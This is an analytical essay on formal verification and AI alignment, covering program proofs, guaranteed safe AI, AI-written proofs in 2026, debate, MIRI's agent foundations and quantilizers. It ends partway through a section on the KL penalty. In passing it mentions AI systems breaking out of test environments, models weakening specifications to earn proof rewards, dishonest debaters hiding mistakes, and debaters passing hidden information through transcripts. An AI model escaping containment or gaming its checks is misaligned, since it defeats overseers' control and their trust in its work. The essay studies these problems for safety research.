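Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Computer scientists began trying to prove programs correct in the 1960s, but by the 1990s most of the software industry had decided to do without such proofs. In 2026, AI models started writing millions of lines of them. How much this helps alignment depends on why proofs were impractical before, and critics had given several different reasons.

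### A program, a specification and a proof

Take a program called *larger* that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them negative. It returns *b* if *a* ≤ *b*, and *a* otherwise. A specification is an exact statement of what the program should do, for instance that for all *a* and *b*,

larger(*a*, *b*) ≥ *a* and larger(*a*, *b*) ≥ *b*.

Testing can check this for some pairs, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to try. A proof covers them all in two cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, the program returns *b*, which is at least *a* and equal to itself. Otherwise *b* < *a*, and the program returns *a*, which is larger than *b* and equal to itself.

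A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Lean, one of the most widely used, treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. A proof that P implies Q is then a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that Lean checks that the function has its declared type, rather than running it on examples. The part of Lean that does this is small, so other people can write their own versions and compare the results.

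The specification above has a gap, because a program that returned *a* + *b* would also satisfy it. To rule that out, somebody has to add that the result must equal *a* or *b*. Lean would accept a valid proof that a program meets either version, and the proof would not show which version the programmer wanted.

### The early case against proofs

The best-known attack on program verification is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, repair its mistakes, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, not just because somebody has written down a proof. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic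 verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", which they thought should reassure him very little. They also pointed out that people's wishes for a program are informal while a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other can never itself be a proof.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof concerns mathematical objects, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. The proof can show that the program gives the right answer if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, but only observation can support the claim that it does.

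Binary search later provided an example. The method finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the target. In the 1980s the programmer Jon Bentley used it to teach readers how to prove a program correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch of Google reported the same bug in Bentley's program and in the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library. Both programs found the middle by adding two positions in the list and halving the sum. Bentley's proof treated these as ordinary whole numbers, but in Java a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round and becomes negative. The Java version therefore failed on lists of more than about a billion entries.

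In 1969, Tony Hoare published one of the main methods for proving programs correct, but he later came to doubt that the world needed it much. He and others had expected large programs to become too unreliable to use unless programmers proved them correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he acknowledged that this hadn't happened. He credited careful management, design reviews, testing, the steady repair of faults that users reported, and extra checks that limit the damage when part of a program goes wrong.

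### Two systems that people verified by hand

A few teams went ahead anyway and found out how much work a proof takes. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code, and its proof guarantees that the machine code behaves as the C code does. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq, another proof checker.

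seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may touch. It has about 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, counts 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design, the code and many new tools, and the group thinks it could do the job again in less than ten. At the original rate, a program of a million lines would take nearly 2,900 person-years.

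The proofs worked well where they applied. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. A few were in parts of CompCert that its proof did not cover, but in six processor-years of testing they could not make its latest version produce wrong code. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since it finished the proof in 2009, although people have found some in unverified versions of the kernel.

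One of CompCert's faults was the kind Fetzer had in mind. The team's mathematical description of a PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of certain numbers in its instructions, so CompCert sometimes produced code that the next tool in the chain rejected. But the team could correct the description once somebody found the error. Fetzer was right that a proof can't close the gap between the model and the machine, but in these two projects engineers narrowed it enough for the proofs to be very useful.

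### Proofs about neural networks

People write an ordinary program in steps that a proof can follow. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large number of trained weights that nobody chose individually, so there is no such structure to use. Researchers have mostly tried to prove limited properties. For an image classifier, a typical one is that small changes to a particular picture *x* never change the label. The network must give *x*′ the same label as *x* whenever

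|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

In many networks each unit outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is the weighted sum of its inputs. If we know which units have a positive *z*, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check the property. But each unit's *z* may or may not be positive, so 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Guy Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) avoided most of these combinations by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 units, about ten times as many as earlier tools had handled. They proved, for example, that some of the networks would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Some of these proofs took hours.

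Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of separate cases, but are less accurate. Suppose two units both compute max(0, *x*) and the output is the first minus the second, which is always zero. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, so does each unit, and a method that uses only these ranges gives an output range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Later tools track how units depend on each other, and they have been used to verify image networks with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to the picture.

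Better theorem provers may not remove the difficulty. Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that breaks such a property is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems with no known fast solution. It also follows that if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true properties of these networks have no short proof, however good the prover.

The property is also weak. It covers only pictures close to one given picture, and it assumes that the network labelled that picture correctly. Nobody has written a formula for what makes a picture show a cat, and a formula for an honest or harmless answer would be much harder to write.

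### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed a way around some of these problems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate. An AI could design something simpler, such as a controller for a power grid, and supply a proof about that, so the proof need not cover everything inside the AI's own large neural network.

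The guarantee can be a limit on probability. Let *M* be a set of probability distributions, broad enough to express the modellers' uncertainty about the world. The verifier then has to show that

*P*(harm) ≤ ε for every *P* in *M*.

Now let δ be the chance that the world behaves in a way *M* does not include. The real chance of harm is then at most ε + δ. If the proof brings ε down to one in a billion while δ is 1%, the bound is still about 1%. Almost all of that comes from what the model leaves out, so a better proof would barely lower it.

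Andrew Dickson made much the same point without the algebra in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a proof gives guarantees about symbols, which apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it well. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Dickson objected to a proposal for a DNA synthesiser that could provably never make anything dangerous, because proving a new sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a living person. He also doubted that anyone could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to start such a prediction, or that AI would improve the models much before it became dangerous itself. He added that a physical device would need continual inspection, because someone might have altered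 it since the proof.

Defenders of the approach replied that it doesn't require a complete model of the world. Nora Ammann, who worked on the British programme described below, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a model can be deliberately pessimistic, and that it can cover a limited setting that engineers already understand. This is a good reply for a power grid, where the specification might be that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Even the DNA synthesiser becomes manageable if it makes only sequences on an approved list, though it would then refuse many harmless ones. The reply is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about anything. Dickson's objections therefore show that the approach can work only in some settings, but not that it is useless.

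Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA planned to pay for tools for writing models and specifications, for AI that would produce the proofs, and for trials in areas such as energy. But general-purpose AI models were learning to write proofs sooner than ARIA had expected, so by 2026 it had shifted its emphasis from training specialised AI to the tools that people and models need to write specifications, build world models and check the results.

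### How proofs became cheap

In December 2025, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecast that AI would change the economics of verification, because a model's invalid proofs hardly matter when the proof checker will reject them and make the model try again. The change took most of another year, and in May 2026 *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

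The largest software project came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each library came with a small program that fed it the inputs. Claude had to prove that this program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, not just those already tested.

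Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or about 33 per instruction. A proof attempt gets stuck wherever the program has a fault, which is how Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

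The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they do depend on a model of RISC-V, a fairly simple kind of processor. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported what his team believed to be the first published proof covering a whole Linux program on 64-bit x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common.

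In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with a five-year grant of £1 million. Claude finished the task in 11 days in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculated that the six billion tokens of output would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. This is only a rough guide to the cost of the proof, because Anthropic used an internal model and Claude built partly on the work of Buzzard's project. An earlier attempt had failed when the agents lost track of what they were doing, but about 7% of the final proof came from it.

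| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, from 2005 | A C compiler | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | A microkernel of 8,700 lines | 200,000 | About 25 person-years, including design and code |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | A theorem with a known proof | 13 million | 11 days, about $300,000 at list price |

The projects are too different to compare exactly. Theorem's *lf-lean* offers a better comparison. In that project, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct, while people spent about two person-days on six very hard statements. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people about two years and nine months, mostly for the proofs. The company sells this kind of work, so its estimate may be too high, but even if it is ten times too high,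 the models still saved people a lot of work.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known proof to translate. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude came up with 650 ideas, and none worked. A second attempt also failed, but it improved a related result that mathematicians had been working on for decades. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The August failure was a poor guide to what AI could do just over three months later.

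Alpöge's proof filled 175,187 Lean files. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that it cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, a reduction of 99.6%. Part of this reduction comes from a compact style of writing. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines, still about 98% fewer than the original (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

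Cryptographic proofs about AI models also need less computation than before. People who use a model over the internet can't tell whether the provider has secretly substituted another one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. This is still too much for everyday use, but an inspector could check a small sample of responses. The proof shows only which model wrote a response, so a harmful answer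 from the right model would pass.

### Which objections cheap proofs answer

Now that proofs take less labour, the complaint about person-years clearly no longer holds, at least for properties as simple as never crashing. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument that nobody would read the proofs is also weaker. Mathematicians accepted the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost at once, even though it would fill about 300,000 pages at the page size Trustworthy Systems used for seL4. There was also no paper to read, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* three days after the proof's release.

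The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified Alpöge's proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof. They could do so because they had divided the work between machines and people. Dozens of volunteers had compiled the files, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers had themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. People had to check only that the theorem, as written in Lean, matched Riemann's hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement in Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 are needed only to prove it.

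Mathematicians also want to read the proof, because they hope to learn from its ideas. Michael Rubinstein's guide to it had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. Nobody will write such a guide to the proof that a decompression library never crashes, and nobody needs one, because the library's users care about the result and can leave the steps to the checkers.

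Hoare's point is also weaker now for another reason. Software became reliable without proof largely because programmers fixed the faults that users found. Attackers look for faults that no user has found, and Anthropic warns that AI can now find and exploit them easily. Ordinary testing was a reasonable substitute for proof when such searches were slow and expensive, but it is a poorer one now.

Fetzer's objection stands, although proofs about machine code leave less to trust. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a data compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, a fault that can let attackers take over a machine. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that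 people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list the proved properties and the proof's assumptions. For the compression program, that list would have included the correctness of the Lean runtime.

The objection about specifications has become more important as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, describe in *The proof is in the spec* what goes wrong when an AI model writes the specification as well as the proof. One model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's version restricted *x* to whole numbers, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any statement follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

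This mistake isn't rare. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning, so about a third of the statements that compiled were wrong. In another test, models' descriptions of existing software in a formal language scored nearly 100% for grammar but about 46% for agreement with the real code. When asked about a data storage program called etcd, Claude produced essentially the specification from a published paper on the method etcd uses. Rewarding a model for finished proofs also creates an incentive to weaken the statement, much as a programmer could satisfy the first specification of *larger* by adding the two numbers.

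Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, since people can compare a translation with the original algebra or code. But a specification of harm has no original to compare it with. The October project avoided this problem because almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and the fuzzing programs already provided a way to test for crashes. Mathematicians also agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states without having a proof of it. People have no comparable agreement on what counts as manipulating a user, or on how much risk a biology answer may carry.

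World models are a separate difficulty. Even if everybody agreed on a clear specification, such as that a synthesiser must never make a sequence that causes a serious disease, proving that a new sequence meets it would require knowing what the sequence does in the body. Easier proofs reduce ε in the earlier formula, but δ depends on biology. They may help indirectly by letting engineers prove things about more detailed models, though they don't show that those models are true.

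For alignment, the change matters most where people can state the goal as a property of code. AI systems have broken out of test environments, and proofs could make the software that contains and monitors them much harder to attack. Such proofs would not establish whether the AI wants to get out or can persuade a person to help.

### What people remembered

Accounts written in 2026 mostly say that proofs were impractical because they took too much effort and money. Anthropic writes that verification used to need years of expert effort, Smith says it was too expensive for almost everyone, and Yao gives the same reason. They are right, but none of the three famous critiques was mainly about this. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote about trust and the informal wishes that programs are meant to satisfy, Fetzer about physical machines, and Hoare about whether anyone needed the proofs.

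Specialists seem to have kept the objections apart. Tolmach and Klaus treat the proof, the specification and the model as separate problems, and so does Keles. Their readers may not make these distinctions. Tolmach and Klaus wrote their article after an Anthropic engineer posted that Claude had found bugs in his code by translating it into Lean. Some people who replied to him concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others dismissed the proofs as meaningless. These few articles and replies don't show what the whole field believes, and nobody appears to have surveyed it.

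Remembering only how much work verification took can make people either too pessimistic or too optimistic about it. Before 2026, it gave them a reason to ignore verification even for small, critical programs like seL4, where the work was heavy but manageable. Since then, it has made the remaining problems easy to overlook. In alignment, people may also remember that verification reached only small neural networks, and reject a proposal to verify a grid controller that contains no neural network. Someone who remembers Dickson's essay only as an argument that verification is too hard might think the Riemann proof refuted it, although hardly any of the essay is about the difficulty of finding proofs.

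## Debate, agent foundations and quantilizers: three ways of recording a failure

Critics of formal verification explained their objections in enough detail that people can still check them one at a time. Few alignment ideas that ran into trouble have a record that good. Debate, agent foundations and quantilizers are three such ideas from the 2010s, and their researchers left very different accounts of the difficulties. Debate researchers published the exact problem they could not solve. The institute behind much of the agent foundations work said in general terms that it had lost hope of getting results in time. Hardly anyone wrote about the difficulties with quantilizers.

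### The problem that debate ran into

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers to a question while a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Training would reward the winner. A false answer should contain a mistake, and the opponent has an incentive to point it out, so the judge needs to check only the point in dispute.

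*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a particular function will return the wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller pieces until they are disagreeing about which version of a software library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

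Irving's team proved that a judge with limited time could use debate to reach correct answers to problems far too large for her to work through herself. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the mistake in the other's argument.

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later, and the team changed the rules to stop many of these. It had no remedy for the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which both debaters know that a long argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

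A simplified version of one of the team's examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding those primes. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and offers two supporting claims for some large number *X*:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X*.
- It has no prime factor between *X* and its own square root.

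Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the two claims together would prove the conclusion. One of them must be false. But if an honest debater could always tell which one, he could also find the factor by repeatedly splitting the range. He can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and her colleagues didn't think this argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics questions, because they could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying and saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones, which may also be long and depend on every step.

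Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks steps at random has to check 900 of them to have a 90% chance of finding the error. If a false argument of that length needed at least 100 wrong steps, 22 checks would be enough. The team concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments that are short enough to check or that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. It thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

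This is an unusually useful record of a failure. The team separated the problems it had solved from the one it hadn't, published examples, and described the kinds of argument for which debate should still work. Anyone with a new version of debate could test it on the same examples.

### What the experiments found

Other researchers meanwhile tested whether debate helps judges. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reviews this work up to late 2024.

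In most of the experiments it covers, the judge answers questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters can read. The debaters may quote from the story, and the judge can trust that the quotations are genuine. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one.

Julian Michael and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 with experienced human debaters from New York University. Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated it in 2024 with language models as debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models this way. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants got more persuasive. That comparison was somewhat unfair, because the judge model agreed with the consultant about 90%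 of the time. In a follow-up, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge that was less quick to agree, and its accuracy in debates still improved as the debaters got better.

The clearest null result came from Google DeepMind. Its researchers had weaker models judge debates on two sets of exam questions, GPQA and MMLU, which gave the debaters no text to quote. According to the talk, they got no positive results for debate on these tasks.

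*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, designed so that judges would not already know the answers. In five experiments with 507 people, debate made the judges more accurate. More than 40 experiments with language models gave mixed results, and in most settings the models showed no comparable improvement.

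| Experiment | Judges | Correct with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 88% | 60% with no arguments |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | 76% | 48% with no arguments |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | GPT-5.2, in one setting | 90% | 85% without debate |
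| The same | Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 79% | 85% without debate |

The last two rows are weak evidence in either direction. The gain for GPT-5.2 was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.044), which about one in 20 experiments would reach by chance if debate had no effect. The loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant. The human results are more encouraging, but human judges are slow and expensive, and training a large model takes many judgements.

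A weak judge may still be useful for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards that a weaker model gives a stronger one after a debate, after consultancy, and after seeing only the answer, and favours debate. It also cites a study of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues. Debate was the most successful method when the skill gap between overseer and AI was fixed, but all four methods worked less well as the AI being overseen grew stronger.

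We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from any of these results. In the story experiments, the honest debater can usually quote the passage that settles the matter, so he seldom faces a mistake he can't locate. Anyone who remembers the 2020 problem as "debate doesn't work" has to explain these successes. But the experiments hardly tested the hardest case, and someone who remembers only the successes may not realise that.

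### How prover-estimator debate handles the problem

In 2020 a reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate starts. The team replied that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and two colleagues developed a similar protocol in 2024 and proved that an honest debater could win with limited computing power. In the software example, the AI would have to document every part of the program fully enough to answer any reasonable objection in advance.

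The 2025 protocol goes back to arguing about smaller and smaller pieces, but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to find a mistake. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

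In the RSA example, Bob knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. If *X* is chosen so that each is equally likely to be false, he can give each a 50% chance. To win, Alice has to show that one of these figures is wrong in a particular direction, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can only guess, which gains her nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

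This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose she has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance. If he treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right, and Alice would have to win a dispute over a tenth of a percentage point in his estimate for each step. The same doubts would barely affect an argument that still holds if only 600 of its 1,000 steps are right.

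The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she can break the problem into pieces she can solve and find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. If the only workable arguments are unstable, the judge will reject a true claim. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

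An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given other claims, when it should have used the probability of each claim by itself. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the revised paper of July 2026 explains it in a footnote. This correction was possible because the researchers had stated their assumptions exactly.

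Readers disagreed about how much the result changes. One was impressed by the proof but thought it should do little to reduce worries about obfuscated arguments, and found the paper's title misleading. That view seems largely right. The 2020 team had already said that debate could handle arguments that survive a few mistakes, and stability is a precise version of nearly the same condition. The advance is that a dishonest debater no longer benefits from hiding a mistake where nobody can find it. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or how much it would cost to train a large model this way.

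Debate also has dangers that better arguments would not remove. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that two debaters could argue honestly and still use the transcript to pass on information they shouldn't.

The good record probably helped, but debate also had a persistent advocate in Irving, who proposed it, was among those who raised the theoretical problem before the 2020 experiments, and worked on both later protocols. A careful description of an obstacle may be much less useful if everyone who understood it has moved to another field.

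### What stalled at MIRI

Agent foundations is research on the mathematics of idealised agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. Standard theories of decision-making treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a player looking down at a chessboard. But an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. Other systems may predict its choices, and it may be able to rewrite its own program, in which case it needs some way to judge whether a smarter successor would keep its goals. Researchers in the field try to find exact theories for these situations.

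The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new programme, much of which it kept private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "at this point, largely failed". It had aimed to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine learning methods.

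Soares said progress had been too slow given how soon he expected advanced AI, but he didn't know why the programme had failed. He named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. A better team might succeed if MIRI had made mistakes, and a more patient funder might help if the subject was merely hard, but neither would rescue a flawed theory. Most of the work was private, so outsiders couldn't judge for themselves.

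Some readers also misunderstood which work had failed. On a forum, one described MIRI as giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute was scaling back the 2017 programme and was still working on agent foundations. The reader explained that he had used "agent foundations" to mean any attempt to understand agency at a basic level. In the same update, MIRI had listed new public work on agent foundations among its most interesting results of the year. People could therefore easily misremember MIRI as having said in 2020 that agent foundations had failed.

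MIRI later turned away from agent foundations, but for a more general reason. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its top priorities. That summer, MIRI announced it was parting with its agent foundations team because Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's work and mentioned no theorem, counterexample or failed experiment that had changed their minds.

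One reader asked for a post-mortem. Another pointed out that an organisation campaigning for a halt to AI development should want researchers ready to use the extra time. This is a good objection, because a shortage of time can't fully explain dropping work meant for a world with more time. A member of MIRI's staff answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. He didn't explain why their hope had fallen.

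Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. MIRI had evidently discussed the team's future at length. A written summary of that discussion might have been more useful to later funders than anything MIRI published about the decision.

### The team that started again

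Two years later, several of the same people were working together again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Gillen announced that he, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their projects include a theory of concepts, work on when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

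Gillen lists about ten results that the team wants to build on, including logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The list is a helpful record of what worked, but Gillen doesn't tell a newcomer which approaches the group tried and gave up, or which of Soares's three causes might also apply to agent foundations.

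The new team does partly address the shortage of time. Gillen agrees with MIRI that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers efforts to delay superintelligence a higher priority. He joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up the research, though he is unsure how much it will help. AI assistance could restart progress in agent foundations if the field stalled because people were too slow. But if researchers were asking the wrong questions, faster work might only produce more theorems of the kind they already had.

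Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in June 2026, now works on both debate and agent foundations. In its launch announcement, it described its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail" and said it wants to publicise obstacles as well as successes. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so the revival is well funded but depends heavily on that one organisation's judgement.

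The disagreement that led MIRI to leave technical research also continues. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate that August in which Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving, asked to show with his hand how much he disagreed, raised it high.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, introduced quantilizers in 2016 as an alternative to AI systems that seek the best possible action. Such a system may do something disastrous if its measure of "best" is slightly wrong, because the highest-scoring action may exploit the error. A quantilizer starts from a baseline of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses among these at random, in the same proportions as in the baseline.

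Suppose *q* is 0.01 and the baseline consists of 10,000 equally likely plans. The quantilizer picks one of the best 100, so each of those plans is 100 times as likely as before. In general, if *B*(*a*) is the chance that the baseline produces action *a* and *Q*(*a*) is the chance that the quantilizer does, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*) / *q*.

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm done by action *a*, which is never negative. If we multiply both sides by *h*(*a*) and add up over all actions, we get

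Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *B*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

Expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. If baseline actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 when *q* is 0.01. This holds even if every disastrous action is among the best 1%, and nobody needs to know in advance which actions are disastrous.

The guarantee depends on the baseline being safe, and it weakens when the system makes many separate choices. Three choices in a row, each with *q* at 0.01, could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely, so a one-in-a-million risk could become a certainty. A quantilizer also can't do anything the baseline would never do. These limits may explain why few people pursued the idea, but hardly anyone seems to have written down why they stopped.

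### The KL penalty

Something similar is common in the training of language models. When developers train a model to earn higher rewards, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*) / *B*(*a*)),

where *P*(*a*) is the chance that the trained model gives answer *a* and *B*(*a*) is the chance that the original model would have. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as they move apart.

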